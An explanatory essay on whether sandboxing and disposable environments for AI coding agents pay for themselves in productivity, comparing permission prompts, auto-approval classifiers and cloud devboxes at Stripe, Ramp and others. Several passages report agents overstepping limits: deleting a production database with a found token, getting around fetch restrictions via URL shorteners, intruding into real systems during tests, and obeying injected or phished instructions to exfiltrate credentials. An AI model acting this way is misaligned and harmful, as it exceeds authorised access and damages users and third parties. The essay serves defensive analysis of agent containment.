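# When containment of AI agents pays for itself in productivity

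## What containment of an AI agent is, and what it means for it to pay

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling tools. The model proposes an action, the software around it executes the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Containment means limits on what an agent can reach or change, enforced by its environment rather than by the model's judgement. The limits can cover files, passwords, other machines and the internet.

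Some forms of containment save developers time or make their results easier to reproduce. For those forms, the trade-off between containment and speed may be smaller than it looks, or absent. Security agencies usually advise organisations to accept containment even if it slows their work. For example, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to put "risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

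### A failing test and a laptop full of keys

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent works on the developer's laptop, under the developer's own account. It runs the test, reads the error, opens the relevant source files, edits a line and runs the test again. The job needs only one project folder and a test runner, but every command the agent runs can also delete any file the developer owns, read the cloud keys in a hidden folder, push code to the company's repository and send data to any server on the internet. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has, which here extends to everything the developer's account can reach.

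A simple mistake is enough to set it off. Suppose the test fails because a database is in an odd state, and the agent's next step is to delete the database and start again. Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped the company's production database in about nine seconds. According to the account from Railway, the company hosting the database, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token stored on the user's machine. The token carried the widest permissions Railway offers. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent called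 deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the interface. Such accidents can also happen without a server. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds.

Better models make fewer such errors, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

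Outsiders can also cause trouble. While fixing the test, the agent opens a software library's README file, where somebody has planted a line telling AI agents to send the contents of the keys folder to a certain address. A language model receives its instructions and the files it reads as one stream of text, so it may act on the planted line. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Checking the tool that fetched the file does not help much. Anthropic points out that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a README containing malicious instructions into the model's context.

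A developer may also paste in a prompt from a colleague's email without reading it closely. Anthropic tested this on its own staff in February 2026, when a researcher phished an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine set-up steps. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. Anthropic found that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model had little to detect, because the instruction really did come from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Only blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have reliably prevented the theft.

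### Supervising what an agent does, or limiting what it can do

One way to limit the damage an agent does is to supervise it. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, its software shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. The agent keeps its full access, so safety depends on someone noticing the bad actions. People get worse at this as they see more prompts, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve about 93% of prompts, which makes this decline plausible. A second model can review the actions instead, but it will also let some bad ones through.

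Containment limits what an agent's choices can affect without changing the choices themselves. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a restricted space enforced by the operating system, a container or a virtual machine. For the failing test, the sandbox would let commands only read and write the project folder and run the tests. A command to delete the home directory would then fail whether it came from the model's error, instructions in a stranger's README or the developer's haste, and nobody would need to identify the cause.

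The enforcement can sit at different depths:

- An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, attaches restrictions to a process, and the system refuses any file access or connection outside them. It adds very little delay.
- A container gives the agent its own view of the file system and its own installed software, while sharing the core of the operating system (the kernel) with the host. It takes some time to start, and somebody has to equip it.
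- A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with a kernel of its own. It offers the strongest separation and has to boot.

How much of the agent is inside the boundary also matters. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox built into Claude Code confines only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and add-on servers still run directly on the host. A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole program.

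A list of forbidden commands is not a boundary, because the agent may be able to reach the same files another way. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives two examples. A rule against commands that begin with "rm -rf" (delete everything under this folder) does not stop a script that deletes the same files. A rule that keeps the agent's file-reading tool away from the developer's login keys does not stop a shell command from printing them. An operating-system sandbox configured to protect those files stops both, because it blocks the access itself, however the request is worded.

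The slides describe every permission system in terms of what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox mode ranges from read-only, through writing within the project folder, to full access, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop. Codex works without confirmation inside the boundary and asks before going beyond it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the aim as keeping the agent productive inside a bounded environment, where everyday actions proceed without interruption and riskier ones are held for review. The case for containment as a productivity tool starts here, because most approval prompts become unnecessary when the boundary makes most actions harmless.

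A contained agent can still do harm. The agent may need to download a package to fix the test, so the developer writes an allowlist, the list of network destinations that a contained agent may contact. Each entry allows more than it seems to. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to be able to reach Anthropic's own servers. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. A contained agent can also ruin the project it is working on if it has write access.

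### Four measures

Four kinds of containment seem most likely to improve productivity as well as safety. A sandbox limits the agent's commands to the files and connections the task needs. A disposable, or ephemeral, environment is a machine or container created for one task or session and then discarded. A snapshot is a saved state of files, and sometimes of running programs or a database, that a developer can restore or copy. A network-off default, which OpenAI ships with Codex, blocks outgoing connections unless someone allows them.

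The measures overlap, and tool makers combine them differently. *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' regular survey of technologies, compares two tools. Shuru uses small virtual machines that reset on every run, while Sprites keeps its environments between runs and lets the user save and restore checkpoints. Thoughtworks calls sandboxing a sensible default and says the choice between disposable and persistent environments depends on each team's priorities.

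### What counts as paying

Containment burdens the adopter, mostly by taking up working hours. According to Thoughtworks, before anyone can work productively in a sandbox, it needs everything required to build and test the project, secure logins to GitHub and the model provider, port forwarding so that the developer can reach a running program, and enough processor and memory for the agent's workload. With the network off, package installations fail until somebody loosens the settings. A virtual machine also shuts out the company's own security monitoring, which enterprise customers complained to Anthropic about in the case of Cowork.

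A containment measure pays for itself when its productivity gains cover its costs, without counting any harm it prevents. This is a strict test, and its result would be the same if the agent never made a mistake and nobody ever attacked it.

People often say that containment pays for itself when they mean one of two weaker claims. The first is that a measure may be worth its cost to the adopter once the adopter's own avoided losses are counted. PocketOS, for instance, could have weighed the cost of a tighter boundary against 30 hours of disruption. The second is that a measure may be worth its cost only once harm to other people is counted too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, records that the outage also hit the company's customers, who had no say in how it ran its agents. Anthropic's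 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a purer case of harm to others. Claude models undergoing security tests, with some safeguards deliberately off, broke into real computer systems in three incidents because a test environment run by another company had mistakenly been left with internet access. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests.

Some invented numbers show how much the claims can differ. Suppose a container takes a developer three hours a month to maintain. If it saves four hours of work a month, it pays for itself. If it saves two, it does not, but suppose it also prevents an accident that has a one-in-twenty chance of happening each month and would take up 30 hours of the developer's time. Preventing the accident saves an hour and a half a month on average, so the container is still worth having, by half an hour. If the chance is one in a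 hundred, preventing the accident saves only 18 minutes a month on average. The developer then loses about 40 minutes a month overall, and only the interests of other people could justify the container.

The strict test is useful because people who disagree about how likely accidents are can still accept a measure that passes it. A developer can notice time saved within a week, but an accident that did not happen leaves no trace, and two reasonable people can differ by a factor of ten on its odds.

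Whether a sandbox pays for itself depends on what the developer would do otherwise. It can save a good deal of waiting compared with an agent that stops for permission at every turn, but it saves none compared with an agent that has full access and no prompts, and its costs remain. Some developers do work in nearly this second way. The instructor behind the UT Austin slides shows students a personal configuration that approves nearly every shell command automatically, and relies on a short list of banned commands, regular backups to a remote repository and a habit of reviewing changes. The slides tell students not to start there. The same sandbox could therefore pay for itself for a cautious developer but not for a relaxed one, even though the relaxed developer may well need it more.

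Snapshots are also hard to classify, because they can both raise productivity and avoid harm. It is sensible to count their benefits as productivity when they come from ordinary work. For example, agents often try fixes that turn out to be useless, and rolling these back quickly saves time even if nothing dangerous ever happens. Restoring a production database after the agent has deleted it counts as a loss avoided instead.

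### Three kinds of gain

The gains from containment take different forms. The most obvious is time saved on a single task, because people answer fewer prompts, spend less time waiting for an agent that has stopped to ask, and have less to clean up afterwards. OpenAI says approvals cause a large loss of productivity, because a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page.

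Containment also makes it easier to run many agents at once. A developer can watch one agent fix one test, but can't realistically watch every command when ten agents are fixing ten tests, and agents that share a folder will overwrite one another's changes. Separate environments prevent these collisions and make it less risky to leave the agents unwatched. The gain is limited to the value of the extra results, which somebody still has to check.

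The last is results that other people can reproduce. If the agent fixes the test on a laptop with years of accumulated software, the fix may depend on something that no colleague has. A passing test is better evidence that the fix will work for colleagues if the environment was built from a written specification. Anthropic suggests that teams commit a shared container definition to their code repositories to standardise the environment. The agent's actions can still vary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because model output involves an element of chance. A colleague can therefore rerun the test and get the same result, but may well get a different fix by asking the agent again.

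Whether containment can spread on its own merits then depends on when these gains, in hours or in output, cover the costs, and on whether a visible benefit makes people more likely to adopt it. When the gains cover the costs will differ by measure, by task and by what the developer was doing before. A bundled safety feature lowers risk and also gives the adopter speed, convenience or new functions, while a pure-safety feature only lowers risk. People seem likely to adopt bundled features more readily, but a feature that pays for itself can still go unused because nobody has heard of it or because it takes an afternoon to set up.

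## Sandboxes that replace permission prompts

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test has edited a line of code and is about to run "npm test", the command that starts the project's test suite. How the coding tool controls the agent determines what the developer has to do next.

### One command under both designs

A tool that relies on permission prompts first checks whether a command is harmless enough to run without asking. In Claude Code, "echo", which only prints text, passes this check, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Most commands do not pass. A test suite, for example, can contain any code, so Claude Code displays the command that runs it and waits for the developer to click. The agent does nothing until then, however long that takes. If the tests fail and the agent tries to run another command, the developer usually gets another prompt.

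The prompt is also hard for the developer to judge, because it shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever its author wrote. Uninformative prompts contributed to the incidents in 31 of the reports. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

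With a sandbox, "npm test" can start at once. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes Claude Code's default limits. A command can write inside the project folder, read almost everything on the machine, and reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the allowlist. The operating system lets the test suite save its results in the project folder, but if a test tries to write to the developer's home folder, the operating system blocks the write and the test gets an error. The developer has to act only if a test contacts an unfamiliar server, in which case the sandbox blocks the connection and Claude Code asks whether to allow it.

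The same limits apply to every program the command starts. The agent's own software could not enforce them there because, as the chipmaker NVIDIA points out, it can no longer monitor a command once that command launches another program. Lists of pre-approved commands let through unwanted actions as readily as lists of forbidden ones do. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that even a harmless-looking command such as "find", which searches for files, gave the agent more power than the company wanted. Cursor built a sandbox instead of making its lists more and more detailed.

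Coding agents rely mainly on four operating-system mechanisms:

- Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a process against a set of rules that can cover both files and network connections. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all use it on Macs.
- Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, gives a command its own view of the file system, in which the project folder is writable and the rest is read-only or missing. It can also cut the command off from the network, so that the proxy is the only way out.
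- Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, limits which folders a process can read or write. Once a process has accepted the limits, neither it nor any program it starts can lift them.
- Seccomp, also part of the Linux kernel, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. It can refuse the calls that open network connections, but it cannot tell one file path from another.

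Tool makers often combine Landlock and seccomp for this reason. On Linux, Codex uses Landlock to control access to files and seccomp to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*).

When a task needs more than the sandbox allows, the user still gets a prompt, but it can be more useful. The code editor Zed shows which extra privilege the agent is requesting and the agent's reason for the request. Zed's agent can never request write access to the ".git" folder, which stores a project's history, because the agent could leave a script there that would later run outside the sandbox.

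Some ordinary commands also fail inside a sandbox. Docker, which runs containers, and Watchman, which watches files for changes, do not work in Claude Code's sandbox. The test runner Jest can use Watchman, so "npm test" may fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Claude can then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, which brings back the permission prompt. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user complains that the sandbox only ever causes failures that confuse the model and then lead to an approval request anyway.

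Setting up the sandbox can take work too. Macs need no preparation, but recent versions of Ubuntu need an extra security profile before bubblewrap will run. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, Cursor's sandbox requires Linux kernel 6.2 or later, and on older kernels the agent goes back to asking for approval. When its sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without one.

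A sandbox does not remove permission prompts by itself. Claude Code can either approve sandboxed commands automatically or ask about each one, and the file and network limits are the same in both modes. The time saved comes from automatic approval, which the sandbox makes reasonable to turn on. Developers seem to see it that way too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the interviewees also paid less attention to requests there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this only works if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

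### What the prompt figures measure

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, higher than the 93% in the company's earlier telemetry. Most of the commands an agent proposes are safe, so even an attentive reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to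 lose, so developers on a real project may do better.

People also catch more unsafe requests when such requests are common, but still not enough of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an office agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt still approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

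Developers report similar habits. About a third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either, since the share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents and 43% among those who had not.

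Permission prompts take up time without reliably providing safety, and sandboxes remove many of them. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (February 2026) that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic's figure is for prompts and Cursor's is for stops, so they are not directly comparable. Cursor may also have had fewer prompts to remove, because its agents could already run pre-approved commands without asking.

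Neither figure measures time saved or output gained. Removing a prompt may have saved the developer only a second. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may spend ten minutes on pointless debugging without adding to the prompt count.

Reducing the number of permission prompts may not save time if people must first set rules to replace them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules rather than a sandbox. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group approved every action individually. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced the average number of prompts by about 40%, from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total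 time people spent was not reliably lower once Yan included the time they took to set the rules. A sandbox should compare better, because a developer who configures it once and uses it for months spreads the set-up time over far more than 18 actions, but the set-up time must still be subtracted from any time saved.

### What an interruption costs

The simplest drawback of permission prompts is the time they take to answer. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16.3 seconds over a conventional prompt. Another group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done so far. This group approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%, but took a median of 38.6 seconds and reported a heavier workload. Organising the same information better only reduced the time to 33.2 seconds. More informative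 prompts therefore take longer to answer, which strengthens the case for having fewer of them.

The developer loses more time if the prompt interrupts other work. The evidence on this is older and mostly about interruptions to people's own programming. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018) cites Parnin and Rugaber's analysis of 86 programmers, who resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks within a minute. An agent's prompt may be less disruptive, because the developer may already be watching the agent.

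Watching has its own drawbacks, however. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, including engineers, designers and researchers. Ten said they often watched the agent work, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and some then stayed away longer than they intended. Participants found it hard to plan around the waits because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Permission prompts make planning harder still, since the agent may need an answer at any point.

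The agent also loses time when nobody notices that it has stopped. One person interviewed by Pu and colleagues reported missing the end of runs "all the time", even when watching for it. An agent waiting for permission can easily go unnoticed in the same way.

Records of developers' computer activity suggest that AI tools increase task switching, but they do not show how much of the increase is due to permission prompts. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that context switches rose by about 6.4 a month among developers who used AI tools and fell by about 7.6 a month among those who did not. More than half of the developers surveyed had noticed no change in their own switching, so people may not judge very accurately how much interruptions affect them.

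The time a sandbox saves depends heavily on how long each prompt interrupts the developer, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent produces 50 prompts a day and a sandbox removes 84% of them, or 42. If the developer would have spent 16.3 seconds on each, the sandbox saves about 11 minutes a day. If the developer would have clicked "approve" by reflex within two seconds, it saves less than a minute and a half. If the developer also needs a minute after each prompt to get back into other work, the saving rises to more than 50 minutes in the first case and more than 40 in the second.

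The time spent reading prompts therefore matters less than what the developer was doing when they arrived. A developer who works on something else while the agent runs could gain a lot from a sandbox, but one who watches a single agent has little to gain unless the prompts are slow to answer.

Even then, the sandbox removes only part of the work of supervising an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. A sandbox does not ease the activities they most often rated this way: understanding code they had not written, keeping track of changes, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct.

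### Automatic approval by a second model

Tool makers can also remove prompts without containing the agent at all. Claude Code's auto mode passes risky-looking actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether each one should go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this works for a command like "npm test":

1. Claude Code checks whether the action is one that it always allows, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Most shell commands are not, so "npm test" goes to the classifier.
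2. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision. It also does not see the files and web pages that the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it looks again and reasons more carefully.
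4. If it still objects, the agent receives the refusal and tries to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic based this figure on 52 real cases from its own staff's sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. Its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In the experiment with the hired testers, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%.

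Auto mode appears to reduce interruptions at least as much as sandboxing does. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. For the same amount of work, that would mean about 89% fewer interruptions, compared with 84% fewer prompts for the sandbox. Containment is therefore not the only way to reduce prompts, though the two figures count slightly different things and do not prove that auto mode is better.

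Unlike the sandboxes, auto mode also has a figure for output. Anthropic says that among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). This does not show that auto mode caused the increase, because developers who already gave their agents a lot of work had the most reason to turn it on. More pull requests also may not mean more useful software.

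Auto mode is easier to maintain than a sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability. Auto mode's classifier comes with default rules that most users can leave alone. It uses some extra computing, but Anthropic no longer charges subscribers for that.

The sandbox and the classifier prevent different kinds of harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and it starts deleting branches that colleagues share on GitHub. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub would probably allow the deletions, while the classifier should block them because the user may only have meant the local copies. But the classifier can also fail. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Even then, a sandbox would stop an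 agent from writing outside the project folder.

A developer can use both. Cursor has added an Auto-review mode, which its staff recommended to the frustrated forum user because it reduces how often people have to approve commands that need to leave the sandbox. Some developers still switch back to manual approval when a mistake could do serious damage. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

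Auto mode weakens the productivity case for sandboxes. Anthropic's 84% figure comes from a time when Claude Code asked for permission to run nearly every command by default. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, so the sandbox now has far fewer prompts to remove for those subscribers. It still limits the damage when the classifier makes a mistake, but for a developer who uses auto mode, it may well not save more time than it takes up.

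Experienced users had already reduced prompts on their own. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to let it run and step in when it goes off track, which spares them most of the prompts that a sandbox would remove. This approach requires them to notice when something is going wrong, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more complicated commands. Anthropic also expects the approach to be much less effective for people who run several agents at once.

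## Disposable environments: clean starts and parallel work

When a developer runs ten agents at once, the agents may overwrite one another's changes, compete for the same memory, and leave behind running programs and test data that affect the next task. Disposable environments can prevent all of these problems, which fewer prompts do not solve.

### From image to pull request

If a team handled the failing test this way, the work would go through five stages:

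1. Before anyone asks for a fix, a scheduled job builds an image, which is a stored copy of a machine's disk with the project's code, packages and tools already on it.
2. The system starts several machines from the image and keeps them waiting. These machines form a warm pool.
3. A developer assigns the failing test to an agent. The agent takes a machine from the pool, fetches the latest code and starts work. No other task uses that machine.
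4. The agent submits its fix as a pull request. Everything else it did stays on the machine.
5. The system destroys the machine.

The warm pool only saves time. The image also mainly improves productivity, because nobody has to install anything and every task starts from the same point. Giving each task its own machine helps both productivity and safety, because agents cannot overwrite one another's work and a mistaken deletion affects only one task's files. The pull request is mostly a safeguard, since tests or a reviewer can reject the change before it reaches the shared code. Destroying the machine removes anything the agent broke and any malicious program it picked up, and stops leftovers from affecting later tasks.

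None of these stages limits what the agent can reach while the machine is running. A disposable machine with a production password on it is about as dangerous as a laptop with the same password. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have done so from a disposable machine if the token had been there. Safety also depends on which credentials the owner keeps off the machine and which connections they block.

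### Stripe's devboxes

The payments company Stripe combines disposable machines with tight limits on access. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account from February 2026, describes coding agents, called "minions", that work without supervision. An engineer usually starts a minion with a Slack message. When Stripe's systems detect a flaky test, which passes on some runs and fails on others, they open a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test.

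Each minion works on a devbox, a rented Amazon server that contains Stripe's source code and runs the services under development. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* says the company aims to have a devbox ready within 10 seconds. It therefore keeps a pool of devboxes prepared in advance, with its very large code repositories already copied, the caches that speed up builds filled and the supporting services started. Many engineers use one devbox per task and may have half a dozen running at a time.

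Devboxes have no access to real user data, Stripe's production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Any mistake should therefore affect only one devbox, so Stripe lets minions run with full permissions and no prompts.

Stripe deliberately leaves some openings in the isolation because minions need internal documents, tickets and build results. They get these through a central server that offers nearly 500 tools. To supplement the protection of the disposable machine, Stripe gives minions a small subset of these tools by default and uses a separate control system to block destructive actions.

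A minion alternates between open-ended work and fixed steps, such as running linters, which check code for common mistakes. It then pushes its change to Stripe's test system. If a test fails and no automatic repair exists, the minion gets one more attempt. After the second round of tests, the work goes back to the engineer, whether or not it passes. Stripe limits the rounds because each one takes computing power and time, and further rounds bring diminishing returns.

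Stripe first reported merging over 1,000 minion-written pull requests a week, and ten days later it reported over 1,300. People reviewed all of them but wrote none of the code. The later figures are less precise. Stripe's spring 2026 *Developer keynote* again gives over 1,000 a week, while *Stripe Minions* (2026), the summary of a May talk by Stripe engineer Alistair Gray, mentions "thousands".

Minions produce only a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted work. According to the keynote, engineers created over 57,000 pull requests with AI help in March. At 1,300 a week, minions would have contributed about 5,800, or roughly a tenth. The comparison is loose because the minion figure counts merged pull requests, while the total counts created ones.

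Stripe built devboxes for its human engineers, long before it had coding agents. Made of Bugs' *Stripe's monorepo developer environment*, an account by an engineer who left in 2019, recalls that a single command could already destroy a devbox and replace it with a new one from a set of warm spares. The main attraction was easier maintenance. If engineers had run the code on their laptops, a new feature that needed the Redis database would have required each of them to install Redis, and many would have discovered this only through a puzzling error. With devboxes, the team that built the feature could change the shared configuration once. Engineers with a broken environment were usually told to fetch the latest code and create a new devbox, which solved most problems.

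Stripe therefore judged disposable environments worth their cost before it had any agents to contain. This is fairly good evidence that they can pay for themselves in a large company, though it reflects Stripe's judgement and not a measurement. Safety also played some part, since Stripe says it deliberately isolated devboxes so that people could experiment without doing damage.

### Running many agents at once

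Developers can also separate agents on a single laptop with git worktrees, which are additional working copies of the same project. Worktrees stop agents from overwriting one another's files, but the agents still share the laptop's processor, memory and usually its databases. *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) reports that three or four agents are enough to strain a high-end laptop. Cloud machines remove that limit, and they keep working when the laptop is closed.

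The card company Imprint moved its agents to the cloud for similar reasons. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), Will Larson describes merging 170 pull requests in his best seven days. He produced 153 with Imprint's cloud system, fleet, and 17 with an agent on his laptop. Imprint built fleet because people with many local agents lost track of their tasks and had to handle a stream of merge conflicts, review comments and failed builds. Fleet can respond to these events automatically.

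Separate machines do not prevent merge conflicts. Two agents can each fix a test on their own machine and still change the same function in incompatible ways. The conflict appears when someone combines their work. Resolving it at that point is easier than dealing with files that change in the middle of a run, but it still takes time.

Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending, has also published figures for Inspect, its in-house agent, which runs in sandboxed virtual machines. Inspect's share of merged pull requests was 30% in January, according to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026), and over half in February, according to Workman's *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (2026). It later reached three quarters, according to Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*. Ramp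 is a customer of both Modal and Linear, which gives them an interest in reporting good results. A rising share also does not prove that Ramp produces more software, because the share would rise if people wrote less code themselves.

Ramp's machines start even faster than Stripe's. Ramp rebuilds its image every 30 minutes, so a new machine has few changes to fetch. *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* (Husain, 2026) says the agent is working in under a second. But Ramp's agent, Inspect, has the same access to the development environment as the company's human engineers, including databases and the systems that test and deploy code. Ramp's machines keep agents from interfering with one another, but they may not limit the damage an agent can do as much as Stripe's do.

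Investors also see a market for the convenience of separate machines. Faisal (2026), in *Stripe Founders Back Hoplite's $5.5M Bet*, describes a start-up that gives each agent its own cloud workspace and pitches this mainly as a way to run many agents without overloading a laptop.

Someone has to review the extra output from parallel agents, and adding another agent helps little if its pull request waits a week for a reviewer. Linear reports that Ramp's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it, and the Stripe engineer whom Vo interviewed expects reviewers' time to become scarce there too.

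### How much the isolation contributed

Stripe's experience shows that strong isolation and high speed are compatible. Its agents cannot reach production or most of the internet, yet they produce over a thousand accepted changes a week. Stripe has not published a comparison with the same agents doing the same tasks without isolation, so its experience does not show how much of that output is due to the isolation.

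Many other things help minions work quickly. Stripe's automatic checks catch common mistakes in under five seconds. *Selective Test Execution at Stripe* describes a system that works out which tests a change could affect, and runs about 5% of the company's Ruby tests on an average build. Without it, agents would probably wait much longer for feedback. The tasks are also fairly easy. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* reports that minions do best on well-defined work such as configuration changes, dependency upgrades and minor refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

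Imprint's figures have the same problem. Larson's output rose sharply from September, when fleet was under construction, but during the year Imprint also modernised its deployment process, corrected its internal documentation, changed its issue tracker and gave agents access to its configuration system. Larson kept the more nuanced work and user interface changes on his laptop, so the 153 and the 17 are not directly comparable.

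Disposable environments let agents run in parallel and start clean, which is a stronger productivity reason to use them than avoiding permission prompts. Isolation let Stripe drop those prompts, but a classifier such as Claude Code's auto mode can now remove most of them without a separate machine.

Merged pull requests are also a weak measure of productivity. One may correct a typo while another replaces a payment system, and a team can raise its count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Larson had set himself a target of more than 100 merges a week. He merged 115 in a calendar week, and reached 170 by choosing the best seven-day period. About 20 of those were internal tools and instructions for agents rather than changes to the product, and some of the rest were not yet available to customers.

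The count also omits the work that a pull request creates for other people. In StaffEng's *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*, Stripe engineering manager Will Maier says some colleagues may feel overwhelmed by "sloppy PRs filling up the review queue" and by bugs they have to clean up. He is talking about AI tools in general, not just minions.

A merge does not always mean that a person approved the code, either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports merge rates from 43.3% for the agent Jules to 91.5% for Claude Code, and warns that a high merge rate with few reviews means the agent is merging its own work. Stripe avoids this problem by requiring human review.

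A better measure would be hours saved, minus the time spent on review, repairs and maintaining the machines. Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory* found no Stripe source for the online claim that minions save $2,400 a month per developer.

### Clean starts and reproducible results

A fix may work on a developer's laptop and fail for a colleague because the laptop has old software, its database contains entries from an earlier test, or another agent changed a shared file during the run. If both people use fresh machines built from the same image, none of these can cause the difference.

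Clean machines also expose incomplete fixes. An agent may get a test to pass by installing a package without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. The test will keep passing on a laptop, where the package stays installed, but it will fail on the next clean machine.

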